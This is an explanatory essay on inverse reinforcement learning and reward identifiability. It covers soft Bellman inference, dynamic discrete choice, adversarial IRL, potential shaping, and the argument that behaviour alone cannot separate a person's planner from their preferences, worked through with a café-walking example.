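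To find the weights, a computer repeats three operations. The backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation, starting from the end. Suppose a street on the left of a corner has one café worth 5, a street on the right has two cafés worth 5 each, and walking costs nothing. The left street has a value of 5 and the right street log(e⁵ + e⁵), or about 5.69, so people at the corner turn right two times in three. The forward pass then starts at the corner and follows these probabilities, which sends a third of the people to each café. That gives the average features the current weights predict. The last operation moves the weights towards the data:

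θ ← θ + step × (observed features − predicted features)

In the original café case, suppose she goes to the far café nine times in ten and the computer starts with a worth of 6. At that worth, the predicted probability of her going there is 0.5, below the observed 0.9, so the computer raises the worth until the two match, at about 8.2. If she went there every time, the computer would keep raising the worth forever, because no finite worth makes a choice certain. A prior or a penalty on large weights prevents this.

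Gleave and Toyer show that these updates also move towards the weights that make the observed actions most likely. This lets researchers replace the weighted sum with a neural network. The argument from randomness doesn't cover neural networks, but the method still seems to work well with them.

The choice between Q* and the soft version also affects the inference. With Q*, both streets at the corner are worth 5, so the model predicts that half of the people turn left. The café on the left then gets half of the customers and the other two get a quarter each, although all three are equally good. Rawat and Rust call this label bias. The soft equation removes it, but if the right street had a single café with two doors, and the observer listed each door as a separate action, the model would still predict that two thirds of the people turn right.

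The word "causal" means that each choice depends only on what the person knows at the time. An earlier version, from 2008, gave each whole journey a probability proportional to exp(total reward), which works when the outcome of every action is certain. Suppose, though, that an alley is open one day in ten. Taking it is worth 8 if it is open and 0 if it is shut, while the main road is always worth 5. The alley is worth only 0.8 on average, so a noisily rational walker with β = 1 tries it less than 2 per cent of the time. Multiplying the journey formula by the chance of each outcome gives 0.1 × e⁸ ≈ 298 for the open alley and e⁵ ≈ 148 for the main road. The formula then predicts that 67 per cent of people try the alley, as if they could choose whether it is open.

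### The same formula without mistakes

Economists derived the softmax formula without assuming that people choose at random. Daniel McFadden derived it for single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in his study of Harold Zurcher's buses. Economists call models of such sequences dynamic discrete choice models. If Zurcher replaced the engine in one bus but not in another with the same mileage, he might have had a reason that is missing from the records, such as a worrying noise.

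In such a model, the person gets r(s, a) + ε(a) from an action. The person knows ε(a) and the observer doesn't. The person always takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), which involves no error at all. If each ε varies independently and follows a bell-like curve known as the Gumbel distribution, with spread σ, then the observer will see

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

This is the noisily rational model with β = 1/σ. The average value of the best available option, before the person learns the ε's, is σ log Σ exp(Q/σ), which is the soft maximum again. So the two fields use the same equations, although one started from hidden reasons and the other from randomness.

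The interpretation still matters a lot to anyone who wants to help the person. Suppose the far café is worth 8 to the woman, giving it a net value of 5 after the walk is subtracted. She goes to the near café, which has a net value of 3, on about 12 per cent of days.

| Why she sometimes goes to the near café | Average value now | If she always went to the far one |
|---|---|---|
| She makes mistakes | 4.76 | 5.00 |
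| She has reasons the observer can't see | 5.13 | 5.00 |

An app that steered her to the far café every day would leave her 0.24 a day better off if her trips to the near café were slips, but 0.13 a day worse off if she went there because it was raining or a friend was there. Her record of choices is the same in both cases. Recording more about each day may help tell them apart, since trips that follow the weather probably weren't slips.

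Ramachandran and Amir's model treats the near-café trips as errors. Taken literally, maximum causal entropy describes someone who values randomness for its own sake, which Rawat and Rust doubt people do. They also mention Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, who derived the same formula for one-off choices by people who must spend effort to learn about their options. On that account, the woman may choose wrongly on some days and still be right not to spend longer comparing the menus. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that the noisily rational model describes an inability to optimise, not learning or exploring. The model would need a β that grows over time to describe someone who tries every café in their first month and then settles down.

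The hidden-reasons model also makes strong assumptions. The standard version assumes the ε's vary independently from one choice to the next, but rain can last all week. Her choices on five wet days would then count as five separate pieces of evidence that she likes the near café, when they are closer to one.

### Larger problems

All of these methods search over reward functions and, for each one, work out what a person with those rewards would do. This planning step takes the most computation. A problem with ten measurements, each with ten possible levels, has ten billion states, and the basic maximum-entropy method makes a backward and a forward pass through them every time it updates the reward function.

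Guided Cost Learning (Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, 2016) reduced the computation needed by improving the policy only a little between reward updates. It uses a neural network for the reward and estimates the predicted features from sampled journeys, correcting for the policy not yet being the best one.

Adversarial methods replace the comparison of features with a contest between two networks. One controls a machine, and the other, called the discriminator, tries to tell the machine's actions from a person's. The machine practises until the discriminator can't. In Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, the discriminator's best estimate that an action came from the person is

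D(s, a) = d_person / (d_person + d_machine)

where each d is how often the person or the machine is in that state and takes that action. Once the machine behaves exactly like the person, D is 0.5 everywhere and no longer favours one action over another. The method therefore produces a good imitator but no lasting reward function.

Adversarial IRL, published in 2018 by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, gives the discriminator a fixed structure so that a reward can be read off at the end:

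f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

The network g is meant to learn the reward itself, while h accounts for the value of being in a better position. In one test, the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy from the 2016 method failed completely, but a robot trained from scratch on the reward from g learned to crawl. The proof that g finds the true reward, up to a constant, requires that each action have a predictable outcome and that the reward depend only on the state, and few human decisions meet both conditions.

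| Method | What the observer must know about the environment | Data | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | How actions change states | A nearly faultless policy, or sample journeys | Fast and simple |
| Bayesian IRL | How actions change states | Even a few actions, though the posterior stays wide | Shows what remains uncertain |
| Maximum causal entropy | How actions change states, in the basic version | Enough journeys to estimate average features | Copes with slips and scales up |
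| Adversarial IRL | Nothing in advance, but the machine needs somewhere to practise | Recorded journeys and a lot of practice | Learns its own features |
| Dynamic discrete choice | Usually estimated from the same records | Many choices in similar states | Predicts responses to new policies |

Bayesian IRL is the obvious choice for a problem as small as the café case, because the computation is trivial at that size and the method also estimates how uncertain its answer is. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that it had worked only in relatively simple environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has since extended Bayesian IRL sampling to continuous states, such as a position on a road. Its method samples values and calculates the rewards from them, which is much easier than planning again for each proposed reward.

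Maximum causal entropy remains a common starting point. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to large populations in which each agent responds to what the rest are doing. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a simplified version to infer from a language model agent's actions how much it values different states. Each action in that setting has one certain result, so the researchers score an action by the state it leads to and skip the longer planning calculation.

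Much recent work tries to avoid the repeated planning. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) recovers values first, then recovers the reward once at the end. On simulated maze and kitchen tasks, machines trained on its rewards did best or nearly best in most settings. Rawat and Rust report that an estimator by Oğuz and Bray (2026) estimates some dynamic discrete choice models up to a thousand times faster and allows neural networks in the reward.

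They also describe "model-free" estimators, such as one that Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain published in 2025. These learn directly from records of what people did and what happened next, without a description of the environment. This is very useful when nobody can write such a description, as with a reader deciding whether to buy the next chapter of a serial. But these estimators need plenty of records, and they assume that people's expectations match what really happens. If the far café is shut one day in four and the woman hasn't realised, the estimator will treat her as someone who knows the risk and likes the coffee enough to take it.

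## What behaviour leaves open even when the person is rational

Suppose the woman is noisily rational with β = 1, and the observer knows this and has watched her long enough to know the probability of every choice she makes. Many different reward functions still fit her behaviour. Doubt about how irrational she is would add further ambiguity.

### Differences that don't matter

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. A perfect planner behaves identically under both lists in every possible environment, so choosing between them is like choosing whether to measure value in dollars or cents.

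Behaviour leaves the scale of the rewards undetermined only for a perfect planner, because fixing β for a noisily rational person also fixes the scale. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change a person's behaviour as long as the number of steps doesn't depend on what she does. With γ = 0.9, an extra 1 at every step forever adds 10 to the value of every policy. But if her walk ends when she reaches a café, an extra 1 per block would make the longer walk more attractive.

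The harmful kind of ambiguity arises when reward functions imply the same behaviour in the environment the observer has seen but different behaviour in others. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y a little and pass through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. Both explanations fit every move. If someone moves the walls so that x is far away and y is close, an agent that values y may go there instead.

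### Potential shaping

There is a general recipe for building reward functions that a person's behaviour can't tell apart. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the rewards to

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

This is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. It works like a loan. On the way into a state s′ the person receives an advance of γh(s′), and one step later, on the way out, repays h(s′). The delay shrinks the repayment by γ, so the two cancel. Over a whole journey, only the first repayment remains:

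[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ[γh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + … = −h(s₀)

Every policy loses the same amount, h(s₀), so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The choice probabilities of a noisily rational person don't change either, because Q(s, a) and V(s) in the soft Bellman equation both fall by h(s), and the probability of an action, exp(Q − V), depends only on the difference between them.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity for this kind of person in a single known environment. Their counting argument gives the size of that ambiguity. In a city with 5,000 corners and three possible actions at each, there are 15,000 rewards to find. The three probabilities at each corner add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 10,000 independent numbers. That leaves 5,000 unknowns, one value of h for each corner.

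One choice of h is especially awkward. If h is the person's own value function V, the shaped reward becomes

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = log π(a | s)

So the logarithm of the choice probabilities is a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly. The woman chooses the far café with probability 0.88 and the near one with probability 0.12, which gives rewards of −0.13 and −2.13. Putting these into the softmax formula returns 0.88 and 0.12. But this reward doesn't explain her choices, because it only describes how often she goes to each café. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a simple version of their method, with no restriction on the reward network, converges to this log-probability reward.

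### When the café moves

We return to the café case, with the far café worth 8. We ignore discounting and set h to 3 at the far café's door, 1 at the near café's door and 0 elsewhere.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the near café | −1 | 0 |
| Coffee at the near café | 4 | 3 |
| Walk to the far café | −3 | 0 |
| Coffee at the far café | 8 | 5 |

The shaped reward subtracts the penalty for walking from the value of the coffee. It describes a woman who doesn't mind walking and likes the far café's coffee only a little more than the near one's. Each trip has the same total reward as before, so both reward functions predict that she chooses the far café with probability 0.88.

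If the far café moves next door to the near one, the cost of walking there falls to 1 and its true net value rises to 7. The probability that she chooses it is then 0.98 under the true reward but still 0.88 under the absorbed reward, which assigns no cost to walking. If roadworks instead double the original walking cost to 6, the true probability falls to 0.27, while the absorbed reward still gives 0.88. A machine that relied on the absorbed reward would then send her through the roadworks to the far café, for a net value of 2, when the near one would have given her 3.

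An observer who knew h could remove it and recover the true rewards, but nothing in her behaviour reveals h. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what she prefers. Skalse and Abate point out that it matters less if the goal is only to imitate her, since an incorrect reward function can still produce the right imitation.

### Fixing one reward in each state

One remedy is to find an action in each state whose reward the observer already knows. Rawat and Rust call this an anchor action. Its reward supplies the one number per state that behaviour leaves undetermined.

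Suppose the woman can give up at any point and go back to the office, and the observer knows that giving up is worth 0 to her. At the far café's door, she goes in about 2,981 times for every time she gives up. The natural logarithm of 2,981 is about 8, so the coffee is worth 8. At the first corner, she sets off for the far café about 148 times for every time she gives up. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, so setting off is worth 5. The walk itself must therefore be worth −3.

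This calculation needs a lot of data, because even if she went to the far café every day, she would turn back at the door only about once in eight years. The calculation also depends on the anchor being right, an assumption that Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous". Suppose giving up at the door is really worth −2, because she has walked all that way for nothing. She would then turn back even less often, and the observer would conclude that the coffee is worth 10 and the walk is worth −5. The model would fit her behaviour perfectly but exaggerate how much she would gain from a shorter walk.

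The best anchors come from situations where the person can leave for good. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people reading serial fiction online. A reader can stop after any episode, and the researchers set the reward for stopping, and for everything after it, at 0. They could then estimate the value of reading each episode and simulate other pricing schemes. Charging for the most gripping episodes and leaving weaker ones free did best in the simulations. Setting the reward for stopping at 0 seems reasonable here, though the true reward is higher for a reader who stops in order to start a better serial.

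### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another restriction is to assume that the reward depends on where the person is and not on what they do there. This rules out most shaping, because the shaped reward usually differs between actions that lead to different places.

Some ambiguity about the reward can remain even so. Suppose someone on a chessboard must move one square up, down or sideways at every step, and so alternates between white and black squares. Adding 1 to the reward on every white square and subtracting 1/γ on every black one doesn't change their behaviour. If they can also stand still, the same adjustment can change it. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly when behaviour determines the reward up to a constant in environments where each action has only one possible outcome. Two states are linked if the person could reach either of them in one step from the same place, and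 the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if chains of such links connect all the states. Fu and colleagues had given a similar condition, but Cao and colleagues found that it didn't say precisely enough which actions must be available.

Fu and colleagues tested the restriction in a simple maze. During training, a wall forced the agent to go round on the left, and in the test it had to go round on the right. When the reward could depend on the action, the methods learned to reward the old path, which was now blocked. Only their own method, with a state-only reward, consistently reached the goal.

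Their better-known test used a four-legged robot, or "ant". They first trained one ant to run forwards on a known reward, then gave its recorded runs to several learning methods without revealing the reward. An ant with four working legs that imitated these runs did nearly as well as the original. The researchers then disabled and shrank the two front legs.

| What controlled the disabled ant | Average score over five runs |
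|---|---|
| Policy copied from the healthy ant | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the inferred state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |

The ant trained on the inferred reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, but it scored less than half as much as the one trained on the true reward.

Later attempts to repeat the test had mixed results. *f-IRL* (2020) reports that the same method fell short of its published performance when rerun. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that success depended heavily on which learning algorithm extracted the reward and which one trained the new policy. The best combination performed almost as well as training on the true reward, while others did badly. The experiment shows that an inferred reward can still work after the robot's body changes, even when a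 copied policy fails. It is weaker evidence about people, because the demonstrator was a program built to maximise a reward, and speed is part of a robot's state, whereas a person's reward often depends on the action itself, as it does for anyone who dislikes effort.

### Watching the same person in another environment

The observer could also wait for the far café to move closer. At β = 1, the log odds of her choosing one option over another equal the difference in their values. Let D be how much more the far café's coffee is worth to her than the near café's, and let c be the value she loses by walking a block. At first the far café is three blocks away and the near one is one block away, so the difference is D − 2c, and the observer infers from her choices that it equals 2. After the move both are one block away, so the difference is D, and the observer infers that it equals 4. Therefore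 c = 1, which rules out the absorbed reward, with D = 2 and c = 0.

Cao and colleagues proved that observing a noisily rational person in two environments is typically enough to find their whole reward function, up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this in terms of shaping. A wrong reward function fits the person's behaviour in both environments only if one shaping produces it in the first and another shaping produces it in the second. No such pair of shapings exists if the actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments.

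A perfect planner reveals less, because the observer sees only which option is best. Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter who can design the environments can still find the rewards quickly. First, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose within each pair, then pairs up the winners and repeats until only the best state is left. A similar contest finds the worst. Next, the agent chooses between staying in some other state and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, and can do this for all the states at once. With 100 states, about 21 environments would locate every reward to within 1 per cent of the range between the worst and the best.

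Amin and Singh acknowledge that few experimenters can make any action lead anywhere, so they also simulated one who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of over a thousand attempts to infer the rewards from a single maze typically misjudged at least one square by more than 5. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible narrowed them down effectively.

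A change in how far ahead someone looks can help an observer infer their rewards, just as a change of surroundings can. Suppose two people have the same tastes but discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and taking a certain street is worth 8 to the first and 4 to the second. The street has an immediate reward m and leads one step later to a reward y, so m + 0.9y = 8 and m + 0.5y = 4, which gives y = 10 and m = −1. Deadlines can also help, because the same person looks less far ahead as time runs out. Cao and colleagues proved that watching someone approach a fixed deadline can reveal their reward function up to a constant, if the function doesn't change over time and the observer knows what the final state is worth.

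The observer usually has to know the discount factors before inferring the rewards. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) describes how economists showed that, without further restrictions, choices can't separate the discount factor from the rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues showing that observing experts with different planning horizons can reveal both.

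All of these methods assume that the rewards stay the same from one observation to the next. This is easy to arrange for a simulated ant but harder for people. A woman's tastes may change when she moves to another city, and two people who differ in patience probably differ in other ways too.

### When the data are limited

Two environments can differ enough to determine D and c in theory but be too similar to do so in practice. Suppose the far café moves only a tenth of a block closer. The observer should now be able to infer from her choices that D − 1.9c = 2.1, which together with D − 2c = 2 gives the right answer. But the move raises her probability of choosing the far café only from 0.881 to 0.891. If the observer's estimate misses that one percentage point, the second equation becomes D − 1.9c = 2, and the solution is D = 2 and c = 0, which is the absorbed reward again. The observer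 would need to see thousands of trips to avoid this error.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a worse case with two states, worth 1 and 0. The person's actions have no effect on where they end up in the first environment, and only a very slight effect in the second. Perfect data from both environments would reveal the true reward, but with imperfect data, a reward function with every sign reversed can fit almost as well. In a third environment, where actions do decide where the person ends up, a machine using the reversed reward would head for the state worth 0.

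They therefore replace the yes-or-no test of whether two environments differ with an angle θ, which measures how differently shaping works in them. For a noisily rational person observed in two environments, they prove that

loss in any new environment ≤ (error in fitting the behaviour) / (k sin²(θ/2))

where k depends on the problem. At an angle of 90 degrees, sin²(θ/2) is 0.5. At 10 degrees it is about 0.0076, so the guarantee is 66 times weaker. Halving the error in fitting the behaviour takes about four times as many demonstrations. For someone observed in only one environment, they prove a weaker guarantee that covers new environments similar to the original.

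These are worst-case bounds, and they can be too loose to be useful in practice. For the usual noisily rational model with four actions and γ = 0.9, one factor in the bound is 4¹², or about 17 million. But the general pattern held in a simulation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour inferred a reward from two agents on a grid, one pushed by a north wind and the other by an east wind, and tested it under a south wind and with the controls switched round. The reward worked better in the new conditions as the original winds got stronger, which made the two original environments more different.

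### Predictions that are safe anyway

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need the true reward function. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows that data can determine some predictions about new situations without determining the underlying model.

Suppose the near café gives the woman a voucher worth 1 to her. Under the true reward, the far café is still worth 5 after accounting for the walk and the near one is now worth 4, so she chooses the far one with probability 0.73. The absorbed reward gives the same values and therefore the same prediction. The predictions match for any known amount added to the rewards, as long as the environment stays the same, because it doesn't matter whether the amount is added before or after shaping. The observer can therefore predict the effect of the voucher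 without knowing how much she dislikes walking, but can't predict the effect of moving the café.

The voucher prediction also assumes that nobody else's behaviour matters to her. That assumption fails in *dynamic games*, where each person's best choice depends on what the others do. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that in such games even a simple addition to the rewards can have effects that the data don't determine, because the other players' responses change the environment. If the near café hands out so many vouchers that a queue forms, the true reward and the absorbed one may again give different predictions.

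## Telling a preference from a mistake

In the examples so far, the observer knew that the woman was noisily rational and knew her β. Nobody knows that much about a real person. Suppose instead that the observer knows the street plan and her policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, but not how she turns her goals into actions. The observer then has to split the policy into two unknown parts, a planner and a reward function.

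Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner p and a reward function R compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. A compatible pair predicts everything the woman does, so watching her for longer can't produce evidence against it.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove it, they take a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the same policy. The woman might love coffee, hate it or care only about something unrelated, and this planner would still send her on the same walk to the far café. Conversely, any planner that can produce her policy will produce it from at least one reward function.

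If an observer knows that a person is noisily rational, seeing her act in a second environment usually helps the observer infer her preferences. Without that knowledge it may not help, because a planner that ignores rewards could also produce whatever she does in the second environment.

Most observers have some idea of which planners are likely, and that idea can affect the preference they infer as much as the behaviour does. Suppose an observer initially thinks the woman is equally likely to prefer either café, then sees her walk past the near one. If she knows about both, she goes to the one she prefers. If she has never noticed the near one, she walks past it regardless of her tastes.

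| Starting probability that she knows about the near café | Probability that she prefers the far one, after she walks past |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.5 |

If she never finds out about a café she hasn't noticed, watching her take the same walk for a year leaves the right-hand column unchanged, because every explanation that fits her first walk predicts the same walk on every later day. The left-hand column is a belief about her planner, which the observer has to get from somewhere other than her walks.

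A wrong guess can leave her much worse off. Suppose a machine fetches her coffee from one of the two cafés, and each café's coffee is worth between −1 and 1 to her. The worst mistake is to bring coffee worth −1 when the other café's was worth 1, which is a regret of 2. A machine that always goes to the far café makes this mistake if the coffee there is the one worth −1. A machine that tosses a coin gets her 0 on average in that case, so its regret is 1, which is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can have.

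Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from Everitt and colleagues, who proved it in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy a machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. This follows from comparing the reward function that has the widest gap between its best and worst policies with its negative, which makes the best policy the worst. The machine's regret under the original is how far its policy falls below the best one, and its regret under the negative is how far the same policy rises above the original's worst one. These distances add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them is half of it or more. Both reward functions are compatible with the woman's behaviour.

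Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose doing whatever works best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the evidence. This is sensible when the evidence has ruled out many reward functions. But if the planner could be anything, the evidence rules out none of them, and a machine using this method can do no better than choose at random.

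### Three absurd explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann give three "degenerate" pairs that all fit the coffee walk perfectly. One of them includes a planner that ignores all rewards, which most people would consider a silly explanation of anyone's behaviour.

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her actual policy, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Anything |
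| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Copy her |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Anything she wouldn't do |

At the first corner, she walks on. The greedy planner chooses this because walking on is worth 1 and the near café is worth 0. The anti-greedy planner chooses it because walking on is worth −1. She never makes a mistake if she is indifferent or greedy in this sense, and every choice she makes is a mistake if she is anti-greedy. None of the three reward functions involves coffee.

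### Why simplicity doesn't exclude them

The usual remedy for absurd explanations is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

They begin with the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. A program that produces this pair can produce the woman's policy with one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. A few more lines then turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, those lines are roughly "the reward is 1 if the action is the one in the policy, otherwise 0" and "pick the action with the highest reward". So if the simplest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and the extra code takes 500, every degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,500 bits.

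A similar argument applies to a sensible pair and its exact opposite. Suppose the sensible explanation is that the woman likes coffee and is fairly good at getting it. We can reverse the sign of every reward and use a planner that reverses the signs back before doing what the sensible planner does. The behaviour is the same, but the explanation is now that she dislikes coffee and is fairly good at getting what she dislikes. This explanation is barely longer than the first because it adds only two minus signs.

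Engineers often describe sensible behaviour with a list of penalties and a program that picks the lowest. If we read the penalties as rewards, the same program describes a person who always picks what she likes least. Because the program is the same in both cases, we can't tell from its length which reading is right.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the extra lines are short. This is a mild assumption, since picking the highest number from a list takes only a short loop in most languages.

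Counting computation time as well as length doesn't solve the problem. It penalizes the simplest version of the greedy pair, which has to compute what the woman would do once for every action it evaluates. But the indifferent planner doesn't use its reward function, so it runs as fast as the policy itself.

Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in one half of the city and the greedy pair in the other.

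A commenter on an informal version of Armstrong's argument proposes looking for a simple reward function and a planner that pursues it effectively. This works better, but the commenter admits that it tends to identify means instead of ends. For example, a woman who works hard and saves might seem to value money for its own sake. The proposal also relies on more than simplicity, because it assumes that people are good at getting what they want.

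### The part without a proof

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour doesn't determine a unique split, that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest in a reasonable language, and that a sensible pair is about as simple as its opposite. They only conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex than degenerate ones.

The conjecture matters because a pair that is "close to the simplest" can still be far less probable than the simplest. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's starting probability, so an explanation that is 30 bits longer starts out about a billion times less likely. If the sensible pair were the shortest, Occam's razor might favour it strongly over the degenerate pairs, even though their lengths were nearly the same.

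They give three arguments for the conjecture. First, a sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is for each person and situation, including why an arbitrary number seems to affect offers for chocolate more than offers for wine. Second, the pair contains judgements about what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about these. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational response to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Third, people have been trying to understand human rationality for thousands of years, and nobody has found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

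However, these arguments mostly show that a sensible pair is complex and hard to find. The conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest description of the behaviour, which may itself be very long. For example, someone could say that the chess program Stockfish values making exactly the moves it makes, but specifying those moves would take something like Stockfish's own program. That program consists of a search method and rules for scoring positions, which is much like a sensible planner and reward function, so the sensible description is probably the shorter one.

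This seems less likely to be true of people than of Stockfish. Engineers wrote Stockfish's scoring rules as a separate part, whereas the shortest description of a person may be about nerve cells and how they change with experience. In that case, someone would still have to specify which effects of those cells are goals and which are mistakes.

A further objection is that the argument would rule out too much. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and they could split these absurdly too, into an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* discusses a similar case, in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist who believed in the angels would still make the right predictions. But if two accounts of a person's preferences predict the same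 behaviour, a machine that acts on the wrong one could do great harm. So the comparison doesn't refute the argument, though it suggests that people trust Occam's razor in physics without proof that it picks the right explanation.

The reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for a 2018 machine learning conference were divided. One praised it highly, while another complained that it made strong claims about people without any experiments on them. That complaint is fair for the conjecture but hardly matters for the theorems, which hold for any agent. The third reviewer pointed out that the regret result was already in Everitt and colleagues' paper, that nothing limited the size of the constant in the simplicity result, and that the draft didn't justify its assumption about sensible pairs. After reading a reply, this reviewer was convinced by the explanation of that assumption but still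 saw little new in the regret result.

It is also unclear how far the proof applies to ordinary machine learning, where the nearest equivalent to Occam's razor is regularisation, which penalises complicated models. In a note on Armstrong's informal version, Rohin Shah writes that the proof doesn't clearly extend to regularisation, though he takes it as a sign that regularisation wouldn't be enough either.

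### With a complete table of behaviour

Inferring what a person wants may be hard even with unlimited data and computing power. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an "easy goal inference problem" in which the observer can do any amount of computation and has a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of experiences. The task is to find any reasonable description of roughly what the person wants. Christiano thought that this was still an open problem.

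Such a table would be far more useful than a year of watching. It might show, for example, that if a friend told the woman about the upstairs café, she would go there the next morning and every morning after that. This would most naturally mean that she hadn't noticed the café before and prefers it, but it might also mean that she goes wherever a friend last recommended and rather misses the far café. The observer could look up what she would do if the friend recommended somewhere terrible, but that is only more behaviour. For each entry, the observer would still have to judge whether she was learning something, giving in or making a mistake.

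Better prediction doesn't help with this judgement. A machine that predicts the woman perfectly can only imitate her. To do better than she does, it has to separate the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should correct, and a perfect prediction includes both. Machine learning researchers normally prefer the model that predicts more accurately, but they can't use accuracy to determine which model of her mistakes is right. Christiano suspected that describing all the ways in which people fall short of their goals would be no easier than writing a complete model of a person.

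In narrow tasks, a crude model of mistakes is often good enough. Someone driving to the airport wants to get there quickly and safely, so treating an odd swerve as a random mistake does little harm. Mistakes are much harder to identify when someone is designing a city or running a company.

### Interpreting a stranger

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can conclude what ought to be from what is without some extra assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of this, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison is a little loose, since "she prefers the far café" describes the woman and doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything. It fits better when a machine will act on the inferred preference, because it will try to correct whatever the observer has called a mistake.

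Donald Davidson and David Lewis worked on a closer equivalent, radical interpretation. An interpreter knows every physical fact about a stranger, including how the stranger would behave in any circumstances, and has to work out what the stranger believes, what he wants and what his words mean. These unknowns depend on each other. If the stranger carries an umbrella under a blue sky, he may expect rain or just like umbrellas.

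Under Davidson's best-known proposal, the principle of charity, the interpreter chooses meanings that make true as many as possible of the sentences the stranger accepts. To find out which sentences he accepts, Davidson wanted to observe his choices and apply decision theory. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that this fails even if the choices are perfectly consistent. In the theory that Davidson and Lewis relied on, choices reveal only a probability multiplied by a value. If the stranger acts as if a trip to the far café is worth 7.2, he may think there is a 90 per cent chance it is open and value the coffee at 8, or think the chance is 60 per cent and value the coffee at 12. Other theories separate the two numbers, but they require conditions that no real person meets or information the interpreter can't get.

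Economists face the same difficulty. Rawat and Rust explain that researchers can't separate a person's rewards from their beliefs using choices alone. The problem is easier when one of these is obvious. A serving tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so researchers can take that reward as given and, with some restrictions, infer what the player believes about different serves. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that what looks like a traveller's taste may be a belief or constraint that the researchers left out.

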